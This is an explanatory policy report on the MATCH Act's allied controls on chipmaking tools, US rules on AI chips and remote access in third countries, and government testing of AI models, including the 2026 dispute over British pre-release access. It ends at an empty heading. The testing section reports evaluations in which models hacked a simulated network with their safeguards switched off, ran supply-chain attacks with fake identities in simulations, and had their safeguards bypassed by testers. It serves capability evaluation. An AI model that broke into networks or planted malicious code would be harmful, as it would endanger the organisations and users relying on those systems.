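Under the April committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allies would have to require a licence to send "key chokepoint" machines anywhere in China and several other countries, and the government would normally refuse it. These are machines that China can't produce in high volume at a comparable standard. Existing foreign-owned factories, such as those of South Korean memory makers, would be exempt.

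The controls would cover the whole country because machines can be moved between factories. Existing controls mostly apply to individual factories, and Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies buy equipment for an older factory and later use it in a more advanced one. The Senate's version of the bill covers every immersion DUV machine.

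Allies would also have to block nearly all supplies to advanced Chinese factories and to named companies such as SMIC, and require licences for servicing the machines already there. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing those machines. Eastland reports that negotiators softened this, so companies will need American permission instead. That could still amount to a ban if officials refuse most requests.

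The House text allows 240 days for all this. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. The Senate version allows 150 days plus a possible 90, for a maximum of 240. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, 240 days would end in August 2027.

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its companies' machines. The Senate version would require this only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security. Under the House text, Washington could claim authority over a foreign machine with any American content, or with a chip made using American technology, which would cover nearly all modern machines. Washington could also restrict the American parts that allied toolmakers need. For example,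 ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting matching rules. But the House text would require Washington to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules, including by granting licences too freely. American officials would therefore judge whether the Dutch government, for example, was issuing too many licences.

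### Why the Netherlands and France object

The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China, so its main objection is to the United States deciding what ASML can sell there. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). In November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that he was working to stop the bill. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

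France has sided with the Dutch. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the European Union would respond if the law hurt companies such as ASML, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. He also said the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. France also has an industrial interest, because ASML is the largest shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral. In December, President Macron and Jetten launched a coalition of European companies to reduce dependence on the United States and China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

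The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on controls rather than have them imposed. When he and several ministers complained to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress. This is difficult for the Europeans because the officials they normally negotiate with did not write the bill.

Some Europeans also see a double standard, since Washington still lets American companies sell some AI chips to China. The same defence bill would weaken this complaint by tightening those sales. Freedom Bunker, drawing on the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes a separate argument that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that many Europeans doubt Washington is helping enough with it. Governments that share this doubt have less reason to give up Chinese customers for an American priority, and this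 objection will probably outlast the complaint about chip sales.

Companies that obey Washington could also face punishment in China. IO+ reports that in 2026 Beijing adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Beijing could also restrict exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

### What allied companies stand to lose

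The controls of 2019 to 2024 did not visibly shrink ASML's business in China, because Chinese customers bought so many of the machines that remained legal. ASML did lose the EUV sales it would otherwise have made there, but that loss doesn't appear in any accounts.

The MATCH Act could cost more. ASML expects revenue of 44 to 45 billion euros in 2026, about a fifth of it from China, or roughly 9 billion euros. Not all of that is necessarily at risk. *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, an article on a German investor website, reports two estimates. Bernstein's Dai thinks a complete ban on exporting immersion DUV machines to China would put 16% of ASML's current revenue at risk, and JPMorgan sees a possible effect of around 10%. On the 2026 forecast, those percentages equal about 7 billion and 4.5 billion euros a year. Dai's figure is not a forecast of an immediate fall in sales.

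ASML might recover part of the money. It expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can build, and another article on the same site, *ASML Aktie*, suggests that it could offer freed delivery slots to customers outside China. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials both get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, so the burden would fall unevenly on companies as well as countries.

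A longer-term risk is that Chinese money will fund research at Chinese toolmakers instead of their Western competitors. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the growth in Chinese suppliers' sales makes the claim plausible. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsors the bill, replies that Beijing intends to push ASML out of the market eventually, whatever the Dutch allow.

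### Compensation or compulsion

Park argues that allies will not sustain export controls unless Washington acknowledges the uneven costs and offsets them. Controls take years of diplomacy, and allied companies that remain tied to Chinese customers will keep pressing their governments to relax them. Offsetting the costs would give those companies less reason to do so. It could also be cheaper now than later, because ASML has other buyers waiting. But compensation would not resolve the Dutch objection that a foreign legislature is writing Dutch export policy.

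Supporters of the bill think persuasion has been given enough time. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls by setting allied governments a deadline and extending American jurisdiction to allied machines if they miss it. The servicing gap supports their case, since it was still open four years after the American controls of October 2022.

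Compulsion did not make the Dutch government move faster than persuasion had. The Dutch rule of September 2023, which followed persuasion, came about eleven months after the American controls. The Dutch began licensing exports of two older models in September 2024, about eleven months after BIS announced its claim of jurisdiction over them. But the American claim restricted the machines while the Dutch were deciding, which matters when Chinese factories are buying as much as they can before a deadline.

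Toolmakers might also respond to compulsion by avoiding American parts. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, according to the Townhall article. Its author voted for that law and now regards it as a mistake. ASML would find American parts, particularly its light sources, much harder to replace than satellite makers did, so any such shift would probably take many years.

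The opinion newsletter amuse on X objects that Congress would weaken the president's bargaining position. Existing law directs him to seek allied controls "to the extent possible", which lets him accept a partial Dutch offer in exchange for something else. The House text forbids him to use the extension to accept allied rules that have less practical effect than the American ones.

But that rigidity could ease Park's worry about whether allies trust Washington to keep to its policy. ChinaTalk points out that the MATCH Act would write the existing controls on chipmaking machines into law, so no president could relax them alone. Dutch and Japanese ministers could then be more confident that American companies would not return to the Chinese market after allied companies had left it, at least until the House version expired after five years.

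Congress could combine the deadline with compensation. The House text requires the administration to report within 120 days on any additional incentives allies need, but it provides none.

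## AI chips in third countries: from the Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company can still use them by going through a third country. It can have a dealer there buy the chips and smuggle them into China, or it can rent chips in a data centre there over the internet. Smuggling plainly breaks American law, but until November 2026 many companies believed that renting did not.

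Either way, the United States needs the host government's help to catch it. Several of the most important countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore, trade heavily with China and make money from data centres, so they have little reason of their own to look closely.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. The range is wide because the center had to infer the total from known cases and reports from the trade.

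Court cases show how the smuggling works. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the central estimate for one year. The smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

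In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro over servers worth about $2.5 billion that a company in Southeast Asia had bought. They allege that many of the servers went on to China, and that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. If that is true, visiting a data centre offers little protection unless inspectors can check what is inside the machines.

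Host governments can also prosecute, but under their own laws. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up, in a case involving about $390 million of transactions. Malaysia went further in July 2025 and began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips.

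### Renting

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips in the years after the United States tightened its controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but there was less reason to smuggle them when renting seemed legal.

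In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered a Chinese company renting somebody else's chips. BIS had also advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

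### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to deal with both smuggling and renting with a single rule. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists them as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips almost without limit. At the other extreme, China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying them.

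Most of the world fell into a middle group, from India and Israel to Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. BIS would normally approve sales to these countries until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. A buyer could get around the cap in three main ways:

- It could order a small quantity, which needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.
- It could become a "validated" company with its own allowance, which Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts at up to 320,000 H100s. The company had to meet security requirements covering its buildings, networks, staff and suppliers.
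- It could rely on a large cloud company from the United States or a favoured ally. Such a company could get one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) required authorised cloud companies to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for such a requirement. Companies that used the exemptions also could not rent AI computing power to users from embargoed countries.

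The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It applied to closed models, whose weights are not published, if they were trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Companies from the favoured countries could still send their weights to most places if they stored them securely. BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to closed models that foreigners trained on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this extension, or comply if they did.

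### How the cap comes to 50,000 chips

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027:

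790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The same division converts the rule's other limits, and the threshold BIS set in November 2026, into H100 equivalents. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a government could double its country's cap by giving the United States certain assurances.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diffusion Rule: country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
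| Diffusion Rule: country cap with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Diffusion Rule: small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule: computing power for companies from embargoed countries | 12,000,000 | 760 |

Fifty thousand chips is a lot for a university but not for a frontier developer. In June 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI already had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in its Colossus computing fleet, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. One American company therefore had four times as many of these chips as a middle-group country could import in three years under its basic cap.

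Such a country could still have trained a large model under the cap. If it put all 49,900 chips in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for the control on weights, in about two months. But the cap would have made it hard to keep up as frontier developers moved to bigger clusters. BIS seems to have intended this, at least for the validated companies. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set their allowances about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

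### Objections and withdrawal

The administration defended the rule as a way to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while still letting everyone else buy chips for ordinary use. The caps also let Washington offer more chips to governments that gave assurances and to companies that improved their security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, described the company exemption as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American AI standards.

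But the rule offended allies that Washington needed for other controls. The favoured group excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members and several members of NATO. Poland faced a cap, while Germany, which belongs to the same single market, did not. The European Commission responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that it should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. According to Gibson Dunn, the official reason for the division was that governments in the middle group had not yet adopted controls like those of the favoured countries. The test was reasonable, but it put Poland in the same group as countries that Washington suspected of helping China to evade the rules.

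Other critics thought the rule would defeat its own purpose. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that it implied a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries dominated the rest. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that countries short of American chips would turn to open-weight models, which China publishes in large numbers. It also pointed to the damage to Malaysia, which had been on course to become the third-largest data centre country by 2026.

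The strength of this objection depends on whether China could supply what Washington withheld. It could easily supply models, but not chips. IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips in 2025 would be 1% to 4% of American production, so a country that had reached its cap would have struggled to buy replacements from Huawei.

The disagreement was never settled, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The replacement came eighteen months later.

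### Deals with individual countries

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one government at a time. The week BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced a plan for a vast AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to tighten its own rules against the diversion of American technology. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Even if they were all H100s, which are less powerful, that would be about thirty times the annual rate allowed by the Diffusion Rule's cap.

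The first big approvals, in November 2025, were smaller. The Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each chip has well over twice the processing performance of an H100, so either approval exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country under its basic cap. G42 might have received as many chips under that rule, but only if it had qualified for its own allowance.

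A separate deal lets Washington ask for specific security measures in return for specific chips. But the terms are largely private, so other governments can't easily tell what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

Washington also began to promote exports more broadly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the packages it chooses with financing and diplomacy. The program is close to what CSIS wanted, since it gives countries an American alternative to Chinese technology, but it doesn't by itself prevent a customer from renting the chips to a Chinese company. BIS's May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries of Chinese companies did not settle how the rules treat renting chips that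 someone else owns.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the replacement rule on 15 November 2026, the same day that the US-led Pax Silica coalition issued its San Francisco Declaration. According to the Bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

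Its main provision applies to data centres everywhere, including in allied countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

A German data centre with 10,000 H100s could, for example, rent 500 of them to a Chinese carmaker without needing a licence for those chips, which total 7.9 million TPP. If the carmaker wanted 300 more, the total would rise to about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would first need a US licence. This applies even to chips already in the building, because BIS treats the change in their use as a transfer. If the operator has a linked site in France that shares the work, BIS counts the two sites together.

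BIS also expects suppliers to find out who the data centre's customers are. A supplier must obtain information about the centre's customer checks, including whether companies from embargoed countries own or control any of its customers. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The checks have to go beyond the immediate customer because, as Holland & Knight explain, the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

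Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users, as online shops and social networks do, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content does not qualify for this exemption.

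BIS also began to require licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the same requirement already applied to about 40 countries. American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the deal involves only preapproved entities.

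### What host governments have to do

The rule places almost all of its duties on companies, so host governments did not have to agree to it. BIS had exempted chipmaking machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan because those countries had their own controls. The data centre provision has no comparable exemption, and an ally can't take over the licensing by passing a matching law.

The five newly listed countries have more to gain from cooperating. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of them, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Malaysia could therefore make it easier for its data centres to buy chips by catching more smugglers. BIS can also add countries to the list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that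 the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. The same site reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule requires a licence before chip factories anywhere can ship certain advanced chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Israel is a close ally, but Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

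Allied companies may be most annoyed that BIS now says the 2023 wording, "for an entity", always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. WilmerHale question whether BIS has the legal authority for everything in the new rule, since BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access and Congress has not passed it. An allied data centre operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice could reasonably wonder how long the current advice will last.

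The rule should make it much harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model abroad. With 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. But a company could rent slightly less than the threshold at each of several unlinked data centres, which would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running many copies of a finished one. The rule also makes smuggling more attractive, because Chinese companies that used to rent now have fewer lawful alternatives.

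### Selling H200s to China

In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced the $160 million smuggling case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s, one of the chips in that case, to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. IFP had opposed such sales a day earlier. It calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how well American companies used the newest chips.

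In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) permitted limited chip sales to China. An exporter may ship no more of a chip to China than half the amount it has sold to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and the buyer must screen remote users. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders.

The January rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The January and November rules together treat four ways a Chinese company could use H200s as follows.

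| Route | How BIS treats an application |
|---|---|
| An American exporter ships to the company in China | Case by case |
| A dealer in a third country re-exports to the company in China | Presumption of denial |
| An American exporter ships to the company's subsidiary in a third country | Presumption of denial |
| A data centre in a third country rents the company more than the threshold | Case by case |

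A company in Shanghai may thus have a better chance of buying H200s than its own subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, and an American exporter can sell chips to China that a Singaporean dealer normally cannot. This is partly logical, because BIS can require tests and set limits for chips shipped from the United States. Foreign data centres may also contain Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than any the January rule allows into China.

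The United States is still in an awkward position when it asks allies for help. US officials want a Malaysian operator to turn away Chinese customers, or to wait for an American licence to serve them, while Nvidia may sell directly to the same customers and the US government takes a share. The operator's government pays to police the arrangement and can see some of the lost business going to an American company.

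## Joint testing of models: the network of institutes and the dispute over British access

Governments have to test an AI model to learn whether it could break into a hospital's network or help somebody make a pathogen, because the computing power used to train it is only a rough guide to what it can do. With chips, BIS can calculate processing performance from the manufacturer's figures, so two governments have little reason to disagree about whether a shipment is over the limit. Until governments broadly agree on what a model can do, they will struggle to agree on who may have it.

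More immediately, if a government's tests show before a model's release that it can break into well-protected networks, the owners of those networks get some time to strengthen them. Britain has built a leading government laboratory for this work, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two of those companies not to give Britain their new models until American agencies had tested them.

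### How a government tests a model

To test a model's hacking ability, testers often let it attack a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research.

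Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. The testers told the model to gain administrator control of the part of the network used for research, but gave it no advice on how to do so. Unlike in the range they used in April, they planted no weakness for it to find.

They tested three OpenAI models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, while the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours and $168. The institute had spent five months building the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time the testers used the range.

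These results depend heavily on the test conditions. UK AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting in attacks, so the test shows more about what someone who stole a model could do than what an ordinary subscriber could. No human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than the testers intended.

However, no human helped the models, and the institute thinks better tools or a bigger budget would improve their results. It calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems a fair description of the models' skill, but a less fair one of the danger they pose to a company whose staff are looking for intruders.

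Biological tests have to be less direct, because nobody can responsibly let a beginner try to make a pathogen. Testers can ask a model written questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of specialists. They can also give beginners a harmless laboratory task and let only some of them use the model. If 10 out of 50 beginners succeed without the model and 20 out of 50 with it, the model has doubled the success rate for that task, an improvement specialists call "uplift".

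CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that UK AISI found models outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work they once could not have done. This is a reason for concern, but harmless laboratory tasks leave out much of what making a weapon would require, such as obtaining the dangerous materials.

### From two institutes to a network

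Britain set up its institute in November 2023, and GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the first in the world with public backing. The United States announced its own the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute.

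In April 2024 the American and British governments signed an agreement to develop common testing methods, share information and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. They also planned to consider exchanging staff. The agreement gave neither government a right to see a company's unreleased models, so each country's AI safety institute had to arrange access with the companies.

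In November 2024 the United States brought together the institutes of friendly governments in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Taiwan and Israel, which are important to controls on chips and spyware, are not members.

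Both founding institutes changed direction in 2025. In February the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, told it to test models from any country, whether open or closed. He said Britain would share the results with its allies even when it could not publish them.

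In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the Commerce Department also told it to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Allied testers were now working with an organisation that also had a duty to protect the companies whose models they were testing from such regulation.

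In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports. The United States remained a member, and NIST reports that CAISI hosted that month's meeting in San Diego, where members discussed good practice in automated testing and reached a preliminary consensus similar to CAISI's draft guidance. The new name is accurate, because the network works on how to measure models and has no procedure for deciding which ones governments should restrict.

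The US government was expanding its testing in the meantime. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said it had updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### What the joint tests found

The British and American institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model in November 2024. Anthropic had given both of them an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each ran its own set of hacking tasks. In the American tests, the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the tasks, and the best comparison model solved 35%. In the British tests, the upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of the tasks at what the institute called apprentice level, and the best comparison model solved 29%.

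The American team found the new model slightly behind its rivals at hacking, while the British team found it ahead. The teams had set different tasks, so their results could both be correct. Governments wanting to restrict the most capable hacking model would first have had to choose which team's tasks to use. The American team also got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts, using methods that were already public.

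The network ran a larger exercise that same month, led by specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore. Its members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, working in several languages, and whether it invented information that was not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. The exercise was mainly useful as practice. It did not cover weapons or hacking, and the testers needed no permission because anyone could download the model.

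Using the same testing software can remove some of these differences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that other national institutes and independent American testers already use Inspect, the free testing program that UK AISI developed. But the software is of little use to an institute that doesn't have access to the model.

### The dispute of September 2026

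In June 2026 Britain's access still looked secure. A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

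On 24 September Politico reported that the shift had come at least partly from the US government. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. The timing was embarrassing for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met President Trump in New York on 22 September and spent the week promoting the institute's work to other governments.

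Anthropic has not said publicly that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. But a connection is likely, because its launch announcement said the company was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access, as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

UK AISI could still publish what it had learned from models it already had. At the end of September, it released results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). This serious warning about an American model came in the same month that the White House restricted the institute.

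### Why Washington wanted to go first

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

There is a reasonable argument for this. A model that can break into hardened networks is dangerous until defenders have prepared for it, and each additional organisation with access is another place it could leak from. American agencies are also closest to the developers. If they find a flaw in software used worldwide, its maker can fix it for British users too.

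The request was also part of a broader effort to control releases, so Britain was probably not a particular target. In June President Trump had signed an executive order promising a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Later that month OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month. By August it was deciding which American companies and other organisations could use the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

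But the security argument is weak in the case of Mythos 5.1. Selected American organisations could use the model from 1 September, but at that point UK AISI, the testing institute of one of America's closest allies, could not. If it was safe to give those organisations access, it is hard to see why giving it to UK AISI was riskier, unless the White House doubted the institute's security. No official has suggested that in public.

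The claim that this was already the policy for every frontier model is also doubtful. UK AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. The official could still be right if American agencies had finished testing each model first, but neither government has published the dates of the tests.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". It said it would keep working with the United States and the companies, and did not publicly dispute Washington's wish to go first. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. This was consistent with an earlier refusal, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to give a running commentary on which models the institute tests. The discretion may please the companies, but it makes it hard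 for outsiders to tell how much access the institute has.

### The reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from Politico's report. Forty days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1.

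The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said in a speech the next day that Britain had worked with the American government and the developers to "retain access" at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles held for AI companies in Scotland. Neither government has published any terms.

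Narayan said that UK AISI was now testing the latest models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, which Google makes. Politico had reported a request only to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement was weak evidence that the dispute was over.

Better evidence came in December with the Zero Energy results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November, about two weeks before the results. So OpenAI had again shared an unreleased model. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because all three models in the December report were OpenAI's and nobody has announced that the institute received Mythos 5.1. The institute does plan to test other companies' models on the same range.

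Those results also show how an ally uses early access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's design, published advice alongside the findings, telling organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and practise responding to an attack. None of this advice was new, as Peter Haigh, a senior official there, admitted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, but the test gave organisations a stronger reason to follow it.

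The United States also benefits by getting a second opinion on American models from a laboratory that British taxpayers fund. The 2024 joint test showed that a second team can reach a different conclusion. This gives Washington a reason to keep sharing, but it wasn't enough to prevent the request in September.

### Relying on voluntary access

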